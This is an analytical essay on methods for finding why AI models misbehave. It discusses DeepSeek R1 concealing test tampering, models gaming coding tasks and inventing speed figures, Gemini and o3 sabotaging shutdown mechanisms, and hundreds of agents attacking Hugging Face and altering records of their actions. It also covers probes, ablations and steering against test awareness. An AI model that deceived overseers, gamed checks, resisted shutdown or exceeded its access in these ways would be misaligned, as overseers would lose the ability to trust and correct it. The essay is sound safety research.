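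The country looked unimportant, since moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate by only six points. Aditya and Gerson then repeated the move after removing the ethical and legal triggers. They also tried removing a sentence which pointed out that investors had been given only a vague description of the client. With those triggers gone, the results were:

| | Sentence about the vague description kept | Sentence removed |
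|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Changing only the country lowers the top left figure by five points, and changing only the sentence raises it by one, so someone who tested one change at a time might dismiss both. But making both changes removes nearly all the remaining warnings. Apparently, either the country or the sentence was enough to produce some of those warnings when the other was absent. The original test of the country showed only that its effect was small while stronger reasons were present.

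The same caution applies to the company's own interests. Aditya and Gerson say that their results rule out protecting the company as a significant motive. Telling the model that disclosure would cause the company significant damage left the rate at 64%, and telling it that the company would probably fail lowered it to 57%. If the model had been warning investors mainly to protect the company, this should have stopped most of the warnings, so the results are good evidence against that being the main motive. But the eight-point drop is larger than the original six-point drop for the country, and they tested this motive only with the stronger reasons in place. Protecting the company may still have had a small effect, or may have a larger one in a different scenario.

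The role of legal concerns is even harder to judge. In the original scenario, a general statement that the operations were lawful lowered the rate by only nine points. In a variant where the surveillance helped a government relocate people to build infrastructure, a similar statement lowered it from 62% to 33%, but a more detailed one citing particular laws lowered it only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson could not fully explain this. Their finding that legal concerns were a minor factor may be correct for the original surveillance email, but it doesn't hold even for this closely related variant.

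Aditya and Gerson also varied who would receive the email. The model added a warning in 88% of runs when it wrote to the board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company considering a takeover. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. These differences rule out an objection to surveillance that applies equally to every recipient. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model was trying to protect people with money at stake. When they asked it afterwards, in 70 runs that contained a warning, it always chose protecting the recipient over holding the company accountable.

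Most of these figures also fit another explanation. The legal review was an internal document, and the model may have been judging who was entitled to know what was in it. A board is clearly entitled to know, a prospective investor has a fair claim, and a landlord has almost none. The follow-up question offered "other" as an option, but a model may not choose it when the list already has two reasonable answers. A better test would use recipients who have money at stake but no right to see the document, or who have a right to see it but no money at stake.

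### Why DeepSeek R1 kept quiet about the tampering

In another scenario, R1 takes a very easy mathematics test and finds a note from a previous instance of itself. The earlier instance had replaced the original hard questions because it believed the results would help deploy the model in autonomous weapons. After the test, R1 answers a question on a form about whether it noticed anything suspicious. It answered no in 46.9% of runs, which Aditya and Gerson count as deception.

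An innocent explanation is that R1 did not think the question covered the note. To check this, the researchers changed the note to say that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, which gave R1 little reason to hide the tampering. R1 failed to report it in only 1 of 86 runs, so the true rate is probably below about 6%. Assuming that the reason for the tampering didn't affect how R1 understood the form, misunderstanding the question could account for only a small part of the 46.9%. The changed note was also a positive control, because it showed that R1 would report tampering when it had little reason to hide it.

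They then attributed the tampering and the note to a whistleblowing developer instead of the earlier instance. R1's rate of deception fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of what it had been, while other models' rates fell by half at most. The reason for the tampering was the same, so R1's concern about weapons could not explain the difference by itself, and something about the earlier instance must have mattered.

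Aditya and Gerson considered two explanations. R1 might want to be consistent with its earlier self, or it might trust its earlier self more than it trusts a developer. To test the second, they had a language model check whether R1's chain of thought expressed uncertainty about the note's validity. R1's chain of thought did so in 12.2% of runs with the earlier instance and 16.6% with the developer. They judged this difference too small to explain the result and concluded that R1 was being consistent with itself.

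This is a valid disjunctive syllogism, but both premises are doubtful. The two explanations were not exhaustive, and R1's reasoning suggests at least two more. In one run, it planned to "follow the note's guidance", since the earlier instance had written that it answered no on the same form. R1 may have treated the note as an instruction, much as it did with the document in the arithmetic test. In the same run it described the tampering as its own, so it may also have been avoiding blame. Either explanation would make R1 more deceptive when the note came from itself, even if it had no general wish to be consistent.

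The note's wording gives some support to the idea that R1 was following instructions. At the end of the note, the writer told the reader that they were another instance of the writer and expressed the hope that they would understand. Deception fell considerably when Aditya and Gerson removed that hope, and also when they replaced it with advice to decide independently what to report. A model might respond to such a plea because it aims to be consistent or because it is looking for directions.

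One more edit could help separate these possibilities. The earlier instance could say that it changed the questions because of the weapons and then reported this honestly on the form. R1 should then report the tampering if it wants to do as its earlier self did, but it would still have a reason to hide the tampering if it wants to avoid blame or keep the model out of weapons. A second version, in which a different AI system left the original note, would help show whether R1 was following directions or being loyal to itself.

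The evidence against trust has a different weakness: nobody knows whether R1's chain of thought records every doubt that affects its answer. If it does, the exclusion is convincing. Doubts were only 4.4 percentage points more common with the developer, so even if each extra doubt turned a lie into an honest answer, they would explain about a ninth of the 39.5-point fall in deception. Investigators could test whether R1 writes down the doubts that matter by using another positive control, a note containing obvious errors. If R1 stopped concealing the tampering without writing that it doubted the note, the absence of written doubt would be very weak evidence that it had none.

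Even a complete record of R1's doubts would not show whether trust explains its behaviour, because R1 could believe that both notes were genuine and still give more weight to its earlier self's judgement about what to do. Aditya and Gerson have some evidence against the explanation that R1 thought the developer's note might be false, but very little against this kind of deference.

Investigators can also edit the model's reasoning. In a method called resampling, they stop a run partway, discard what the model wrote next and have it continue again. Aditya and Gerson repeatedly rejected sentences in which R1 mentioned who wrote the note, so that it had to reach its answer without them. Deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. The sentences therefore contributed to the deception, rather than only commenting on a decision that R1 would have made anyway.

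The fall was 13.9 points, about a third of the fall from changing the writer to a developer. The rest of the effect may come from sentences that the filter missed, or from an influence that never appears in R1's text. Resampling also can't distinguish between the explanations above, because a model would mention the earlier instance whether it was following directions, avoiding blame or being consistent. In the two transcripts that Aditya and Gerson tested sentence by sentence, one of the most influential sentences was R1's statement that the previous instance had answered no to avoid detection. They accept that their evidence doesn't settle exactly what self-consistency means. They have shown more securely that R1's concealment depended on who had done the tampering, why they did it and how the note was worded.

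### What a failed prediction is worth

Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts in 13% of runs of the coding task, and did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix. *Model Incrimination* concludes from this that the model has a real disposition towards actions that take less effort.

The investigators also tested whether the model had misunderstood the instructions. If it sincerely thought that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same task as an outside observer, but it never did. This is evidence against a misunderstanding, though perhaps not strong evidence. After Kimi K2 Thinking had read the file in the number game, Aditya and Gerson asked whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they showed it the same kind of run as somebody else's work, it never said yes. This model's answers as an observer can differ from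 its answers about its own actions, so they are poor evidence of how it understood the task while doing it.

It is harder to establish whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that it was going against the user's wishes. If it knew, it might try to hide what it had done, so investigators let it choose between a narrow review of its work that would miss a shortcut and a broad review that would expose one. It did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the work properly.

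This result has several possible explanations even if the model knew. It may have realised that the choice was a test, or failed to see that the narrow review would protect it. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but unwilling to cover one up. *Model Incrimination* therefore treats the case as an absence of evidence and says that such confounds limit confidence in the conclusion.

A failed prediction is stronger evidence against a hypothesis when the test was more likely to succeed if the hypothesis were true. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that the model knew a relevant fact, and that a model which didn't know it would never show the effect. If the test would detect this knowledge 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability that the model knew to about 9%. If the test would detect it 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 41%. Without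 a positive control, investigators don't know which detection rate applies.

A later experiment gave a similar choice to GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model that wrote in its chain of thought about how to cheat on the task without getting caught. When it had cheated, it almost always chose the narrow review, and when it was shown an honest run, it always chose the broad one. So the test can detect concealment in at least one model, but it might not detect it in Kimi K2 Thinking, which may understand the choice differently or have different scruples.

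A better control would use Kimi K2 Thinking itself, and the number game comes close to this. When Aditya and Gerson told the model that they had no logs and that models with illegitimate solutions would be disqualified, it made up an account of an honest search in 4 of 20 cases. So it sometimes covers up cheating, at least under threat. If it did so at the same rate in the coding task, there would be about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no cover-ups in ten runs. This is only a rough guide because the two tasks are so different, but it suggests that a small test could easily miss a real tendency.

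A successful prediction is usually easier to interpret than a null result, which a badly designed test can produce for almost any reason. Few other explanations would have led anyone to expect shortcuts to decline with the number of errors.

### Task gaming and its several causes

In August 2026, researchers extended this method from single incidents to a broad pattern called task gaming, in which a model does something that looks like completing a task but isn't. They tested two simple explanations. One is that task gaming is a crude habit from training that the model applies regardless of circumstances. The other is that the model is trying to follow instructions but misjudges them.

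The main subject was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to R1. In one environment, it had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing their appearance. It was to submit the work if it succeeded and undo its changes if it failed. The automatic test for checking the result was out of service. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts, noted that the automatic checks would not catch this, and submitted the work anyway. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs.

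The researchers returned to a point just before that decision and inserted a message saying that the test was working again. When they reran the model from there, the gaming stopped. The message might have worked merely by reminding the model of the requirements, so they also tried one saying that the test was still out of service, which had little effect. This control makes the result much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because the two messages raised the same subject and differed mainly in whether anyone would check.

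Other edits also gave evidence against a crude habit. One faulty test required code to report that 7 is not a prime number. V4 Pro was more likely to write code that gave this wrong answer when a single failure meant no credit than when it would still receive five sixths. In the coding task where Kimi K2 Thinking had taken shortcuts, threatening V4 Pro with review by a senior engineer reduced its shortcuts more than threatening it with a check by a simple text-matching program.

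Part of the case against instruction-following is that models often kept working after their instructions changed. When V4 Pro was just short of the time limit, the researchers told it that the project was over, that nobody would keep the work and that nothing further was needed. It often carried on, as did Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, even when the message asked Gemini to end the session. The models may have given more weight to the original request than to the later message, but this explanation is less plausible the more explicit the later message is. In one run, V4 Pro also wrote that it was very close to the target and would try one more thing.

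Reading such remarks is not enough to establish a motive. In the faulty-test task, V4 Pro often decided to be honest and then wrote that it wanted to pass. The researchers removed five of these sentences and had the model continue repeatedly without them. On average, the sentences raised the rate of cheating by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1 to 11), so they made little measurable difference to what the model did next. The sentences might still reflect a lasting disposition that shaped the rest of the run, which removing one sentence would not reveal.

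Another round of the chart task counts against a third simple explanation, that models cheat when they think nobody will notice, at least as a general account. The computer was overloaded, so its speed measurements were unreliable, and V4 Pro used rough calculations to persuade itself that the program was probably fast enough. It submitted the work in 73 of 96 runs without an announcement that the automatic test was working again, and in 55 of 57 runs with one. In its reasoning, the model was willing to let the test decide. V4 Pro gamed the task in both rounds, but fear of detection affected its behaviour in only one of them.

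GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, called its own behaviour cheating and took steps to conceal it. Several models also made false claims in their final reports with no sign of planning in the chain of thought. In one such case, V4 Pro invented speed measurements in 38 of 100 repeated continuations. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected an intention to deceive or a trained habit of writing impressive reports.

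These edits refuted the claims that task gaming is only a crude habit and that it is only instruction-following. A few clear counterexamples, even rare ones, are enough to refute claims that general. But they don't show how much task gaming has either cause, so each explanation may still be correct for many incidents. The researchers say that the case with the disabled test proves only that beliefs about oversight can matter.

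### When several methods agree

Since no single edit is conclusive, Aditya and Gerson recommend combining methods that have different weaknesses. Agreement between the methods is strong evidence if they are independent. For example, if each of three independent methods has a 20% chance of wrongly supporting an explanation, the chance that all three do so is only 0.8%. In R1's case, changing the note's source, grading the chain of thought and resampling it all indicated that the earlier instance mattered, and it would be surprising if all three were wrong.

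But suppose there is also a 10% chance of a flaw that misleads every method at once. The chance that they all wrongly agree is then above 10%, and adding more methods with the same flaw will not bring it below 10%. Investigators therefore need to check what their methods have in common, which matters more than how many they use.

In the funding-email study, Aditya and Gerson used five other methods alongside their edits. They graded the chain of thought, made the model justify its changes, asked what it would do from an outside perspective, questioned it after the run and had it rank its motives. All five depend on what the model writes about its reasons. If the model is mistaken about itself, or has learned which motives sound respectable, all five could be wrong in the same direction. The edits are useful here because they measure what the model does.

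The five methods didn't entirely agree. The model's justifications mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics, but when it had to rank its motives, it put human rights first. Aditya and Gerson treat the ranking as support for their conclusion because it matches the edits. That is reasonable, but if investigators use the edits to decide which self-reports to believe, the self-reports add less independent support than a simple count of the methods that agree would imply.

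A more serious blind spot is that the methods all relied on the same list of candidate causes. The investigators' earlier analysis supplied the motives that the model ranked, the factors that the investigators edited, and the categories that a language model used to grade the text. If the true cause was who had a right to see the legal review, the methods could all have agreed without revealing it. Under the earlier bound, agreement between methods can lower the probabilities of the listed rivals, but it leaves the probability of the catch-all almost unchanged unless at least one method could have produced an answer that nobody had thought to look for.

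## What did investigators conclude about shutdown resistance and the July 2026 Hugging Face attack?

Investigators came to doubt the first explanation in both cases. Two researchers at Google DeepMind concluded that models had resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear, and that the behaviour could be explained without a survival drive. METR concluded that OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored. The DeepMind researchers could run their scenario thousands of times, while METR could not rerun the attack. Neither investigation ruled out every serious alternative.

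### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even after being warned that a shutdown might come and told to allow it. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same less often.

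Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar scenario to find out why. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch problems one at a time with a command and submit all its answers at the end. A notice with the third problem said that the next use of the command would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed would lose its work. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini used the command immediately. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so a model that looked through some files and then shut down would fail DeepMind's test but not Palisade's.

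They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No priority statement, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

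In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. This gave Rajamanoharan and Nanda the idea for the third version. They also tried the last three versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and both models complied in all 500 runs of each version.

### What the clearer instruction ruled out

These results rule out a survival drive strong enough to override a clear instruction, at least with this wording. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

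They are much weaker evidence against a mild drive. When Gemini learned that it would be wiped, it was also clearly instructed to allow this, and that instruction would have outweighed a mild wish to survive. The researchers could instead have added the threat to the second version, where Gemini complied only 84% of the time and even a small extra reluctance might have lowered the figure. The final version is better evidence because the task was finished, leaving Gemini hardly any reason to refuse except self-preservation, but it still included a plain request to shut down.

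Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that self-preservation may have played some part, but they argue that the scenario is poor evidence for it because the wording of the instructions has such a large effect. Their experiments support this well. Their claim that the resistance was a direct result of ambiguous instructions is harder to establish, because ambiguity and self-preservation could both be present in the same run, and other causes are possible. As with Hopman and colleagues' blackmail prompt, changing the instructions shows only that they mattered.

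A drive to complete the task fits much of the data. It explains why Gemini resisted when a shutdown would make it lose its answers, why it kept writing about the unfinished work, and why it complied once it had submitted everything. It also explains the effect of the clearer instruction, which amounted to telling Gemini not to worry about the maths problems. That edit both ranked the two instructions and made the task less important. It also added a reminder to keep using the command, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

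In Aditya and Gerson's terms, the drive to finish would be the motivating factor and the ambiguity would be an enabling factor. Unclear instructions allow a model to put the task first, but they don't give it a reason to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda come close to this view when they describe the resistance as a misguided attempt to complete what Gemini took to be its main goal.

Gemini may also have thought that the shutdown notice was a puzzle. It raised this possibility in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of those with one. As a share of all runs, non-compliant runs in which Gemini voiced this suspicion fell from about 31% without the warning to about 14% with it, while non-compliant runs without the suspicion fell from about 62% to under 2%. The warning seems to have stopped nearly all the resistance except where Gemini suspected a trick. These figures depend on classifications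 of the chains of thought by another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a sample of which people checked. A suspicion that Gemini wrote down also may not have caused what it did.

### The argument over self-preservation

In the online discussion of the study, one commenter argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal and a capable model will notice this. On this view, Gemini recognised a reason to prevent the shutdown, and a clear instruction outweighed that reason but did not remove it. Developers could keep adding instructions for particular cases, but the model would still reason the same way and might act on that reasoning in cases where nobody had added one.

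Nanda replied that there are two kinds of instrumental reason, meaning a reason to do something because it helps with something else. A model has a narrow one if a shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. It has a general one if training has led it to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. He thought narrow reasons and instruction-following explained all the observations, so there was no need to assume a general tendency. He didn't claim to have ruled one out, but he no longer considered this case evidence for it.

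The commenter replied that the worry had always been about narrow reasons. If almost every task gives a model some reason to avoid shutdown, the model can work out that reason each time without having any lasting drive. Nanda thought the difference mattered because developers can add an overriding rule for a model that takes its goals from the prompt, but a model with its own goal in every context might ignore that rule.

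The two largely agree about what Gemini did but disagree about how dangerous it is. Their disagreement lasted partly because "self-preservation" was too vague to be a proper candidate cause. The experiments are strong evidence against a strong, general drive for self-preservation, but very weak evidence against a narrow reason for it that is very close to a drive to finish the task.

Another commenter doubted that the instructions were ambiguous, arguing that someone told to let anyone who wants their pen have it wouldn't hide the pen during a maths quiz. The researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. The problems were trivial and the shutdown notice was sudden and dramatic, so a player might well think the notice was part of the game.

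Anthropic's blackmail experiments raised a further objection. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would share their goals, which an unfinished task does not easily explain. Anthropic suspected a combination of an inherent desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. These results are a good reason to keep a general drive for self-preservation among the possible causes, but they come from a different scenario, so they do little to show that such a drive affected Gemini's behaviour in this one.

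### Palisade's later results

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda put Palisade's wording into their own scenario, it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence that small differences in wording matter a lot, and said that neither set of results ruled out a mild preference for survival.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's larger study, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The rates differed substantially between models and changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction. The highest rate was 97% (95% confidence interval 96 to 98), despite an explicit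 instruction not to interfere.

Ambiguity in the ordinary sense is a poor explanation of that figure, since the model could hardly have been unsure whether it was allowed to interfere. It might still have been unsure which of two clear instructions took priority, or have decided that the task did. The ambiguity explanation therefore has to refer to a conflict of priorities, which again raises the question of why the model put the task first.

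Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues call this surprising. Developers usually intend the system prompt to have more authority, so putting the shutdown rule there should have helped if models resisted only because it was unclear which instruction ranked higher. Nanda's own example of an overriding rule was a sentence in the system prompt. The result doesn't refute his reply, since a better sentence might work, but putting a rule in the system prompt is evidently not enough.

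Palisade's researchers also connect the resistance with incomplete tasks, as the paper's title suggests. The two teams are closer on this point than the dispute over survival drives makes them seem.

### How to separate the remaining candidates

In these scenarios, a shutdown both stops the model and leaves its task unfinished, so an experiment needs to separate these effects. DeepMind's final version stopped the model when it had nothing left to do. The missing counterpart experiment would keep the model running but delete the remaining problems, with the instructions otherwise unchanged. If models sabotaged the deletion as often as they sabotage a shutdown, a drive to finish the task could explain both. If they allowed the deletion but still resisted shutdown during a task, self-preservation would become much more plausible.

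Researchers looking for a mild wish to survive also need a test in which no instruction opposes it. A model could choose between two commands that both submit its answers, one of which then shuts it down. A second version, in which that command shuts down an unrelated machine, would show whether models avoid any command that looks destructive. Setting the choice within an ordinary office task, with the shutdown presented as routine maintenance, would give the model less reason to suspect that the task is a puzzle. As a positive control, researchers could train a model to value its own survival and check that the test detects this.

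### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

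METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought.

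The best argument for this is that the agents had little use for an answer key. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and many of the agents on the board were confident that their task was impossible. Within hours, they had also worked out another way to produce the flags. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version made no such check. An agent that expected one had a strong reason to learn about the scorer, but little reason to steal a flag it could already produce.

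METR also had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers wrote down. All 100 had joined in the busiest hour, and each could receive several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
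| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely separate the two main explanations, because at least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels. When the labelling agent chose one main reason for each attacker, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR notes that the two reasons are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted the records for some purpose other than copying a solution. Both are ways of trying to pass the task, so that broader aim is more certain than which of the two reasons an agent had.

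The 100 agents' accounts are also not independent evidence, because most of the attackers were copies of one model and they read one another's messages. Many agents could have taken the reason they wrote down from one agent's theory about the scorer. The agents that started the effort may also have had different reasons from those that joined at its peak. One of the main coordinators hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task, and thought that even failed attempts might contain something new. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

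### Other motives

METR looked for signs that the agents had misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that the task was meant to include it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is good evidence that the agents did not make the kind of innocent mistake that Gemini may have made about the shutdown notice.

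Many agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, though altering records could easily be taken for an attempt to escape human oversight. In its scans, METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

Helping other agents was probably a motive more often than the 21 times it was labelled. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to gather information for the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it thought it could no longer succeed, as some of these agents did. A researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the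 behaviour arose in training, so METR left this possibility open.

### How firm is METR's conclusion?

METR says only that the attack "seemed" mainly motivated by the scorer, and that it had no time to inspect the labels in detail. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had deceptively given a malicious change an innocent description. This bias would make hostile motives harder to find, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it deliberately.

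The agents probably did not fake their chains of thought for the scorer. They wanted to falsify records of their actions, but a scan for attempts to manipulate their reasoning found none. The agents could still have had a motive that they never put into words.

METR could not test its explanation by rerunning the incident with changes, as Anthropic had done with its own, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. METR could not query the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. In a long discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained about the lack of access to the model and the narrow scope that OpenAI had agreed to.

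If the model were available, the most useful edit would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If they originally attacked because of the scorer, most should then submit their flags without attacking Hugging Face. If many still attacked, exploration, helping others or gathering resources would look more important. The test would be hard to set up because each agent was responding to messages from hundreds of others, so investigators would also have to recreate the board.

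The incident included one rough substitute for this test. A leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to exploit. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access only to pass its task would be expected to do this. However, the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the coordinator may just have run out of budget.

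## What can measurements inside the network rule out?

Investigators who have a copy of a model can look for a cause inside the network as well as in the prompt. They can read the activations to find out what information the network held, or alter them to find out what a behaviour depends on. Neither method rules out many possible causes outright, because a network can hold information it doesn't use and can often produce the same behaviour in more than one way.

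### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept in a network's activations. Suppose investigators want to know whether the coding agent represented the deleted code as a monitor. They run the model on many programs, some of which are monitors, and record the activations at one layer (one stage of the network's computation). A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results into a score. The investigators adjust the weights until monitors score high and other programs score low, check the probe on new programs, and then apply it to the activations from the incident.

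A high probe score counts against the explanation that the agent didn't know what the code was for, but it doesn't show that this information affected the deletion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work showing that probes can detect features that a network has carried over from its input but doesn't use. A probe may also respond to something that accompanied the concept, such as security vocabulary in the monitors' comments.

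A low score rules out less, because the information may be at another layer or in a form too complicated for this probe to detect. Investigators can test the probe on a positive control, such as a case where the agent has just correctly described a program as a monitor. If the probe scores low there too, a low score in the incident is very little evidence that the information was absent.

A probe tests only for a concept that somebody chose. Sparse autoencoders are less restricted because they break activations into many features at once. Natural-language autoencoders, which are trained to describe an activation in free-form text, are also less restricted. Both tools support the same kind of conclusion as a probe, but with more room for error, since features can be misnamed and a description may include plausible details that aren't in the activation. If a monitor appears in neither tool's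 output, that rules out very little, because both can miss things.

### Altering the activations

Investigators have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses a particular component or pattern. In an ablation, they run the model with one component's output replaced by zero or by its average value, and check whether the behaviour persists. They can also remove a pattern spread across many activations, as researchers did with one that seemed to underlie refusals.

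If removing a component stops the behaviour, the network needed that component under those conditions, so investigators can reject the idea that it played no part. But the removal may only have damaged a general ability that the behaviour depends on. For example, an agent that can no longer read code will also stop deleting monitors. Investigators should therefore check that the agent can still do other tasks, and that removing a random component of similar size doesn't also stop the behaviour.

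If the behaviour continues after a component is removed, the component may still have been one of its causes. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed components of language models that they had already identified as causally important, and the behaviour did not change, because other pathways could perform the same function. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and it is also known as self-repair. It resembles the truth table in which either of two sentences was enough to make the agent delete its monitor.

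Researchers still treat self-repair as an unsolved problem. Méloux and colleagues list it among the reasons causal methods give ambiguous answers, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite it as a reason not to call any one pathway "the" mechanism. An ablation that has no effect therefore rules out only the claim that the component was indispensable. Investigators can learn more by also removing the suspected backup component, but they have to find it first.

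Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the agent deletes a program when a comment calls it a monitor, but leaves the same program alone when the comment calls it a calculator. Investigators run the model on both prompts and copy part of the activations from the monitor run into the calculator run. If the agent now deletes the program, the copied part was enough to cause the deletion in that setting. Other parts might have been enough too, and the agent might have deleted the program in the monitor run without this part. To test whether the deletion needed this part, investigators copy the same part from the calculator run into the monitor run and see whether the deletion stops. Joshi and colleagues recommend copying in both directions.

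Even a successful patch may not show how the network normally works. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a selected combination of activations can switch on a pathway other than the one under study. Investigators can guard against this by checking that the same pathway is active in ordinary runs, and that blocking it there stops the behaviour. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the network may spread the relevant information over several places, so that no single one is enough.

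Steering adds a pattern to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations at some layer, v for the pattern and α for its strength. A negative α suppresses the pattern. One way to find v is to take the average activations on one set of prompts and subtract the average on a contrasting set.

If the behaviour changes with α, investigators have found a way to control it. They haven't yet shown that v represents the concept they named it after, because v may mix several concepts, and a large α may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If the behaviour doesn't change, they may have chosen the wrong layer or too small an α.

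### Does good behaviour depend on noticing the test?

A model that behaves well in a safety test may do so because it recognises the test. Investigators can't easily find out by asking. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests to the model that it is being tested. Investigators also can't rely on making the test more realistic, because they may not know which details the model noticed.

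Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes an attempt to settle the question by suppressing patterns inside the model that represent being tested. Anthropic then put the model through longer audits and through honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers took some of the patterns from sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations and derived others from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Suppressing the patterns made the model say less often that it was being tested, and sometimes made it misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when the researchers subtracted the pattern.

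This is evidence against the view that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour had nothing to do with recognising tests. But subtracting almost any strong pattern might disturb a model enough to make it behave badly, so the 8% has to be compared with the rate after subtracting unrelated patterns of the same strength.

The 8% figure also doesn't show that the model would behave well in the other 92% of cases if it believed they were real, because the steering may not have fully suppressed its awareness of being tested. If the suppression worked in only half of the runs, and the model misbehaved only in those, then it misbehaved in 16% of them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic repeated the experiment on that later model, steering reduced what the model said about being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness.

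It is also unclear what the researchers suppressed. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic reports that steering Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. One explanation is that Opus 4.6 will help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. The other is that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Thezvi thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. One approach would be to test whether the same representations are active during genuine attempts at misuse, and whether suppressing them makes the model refuse less often. If both are true, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

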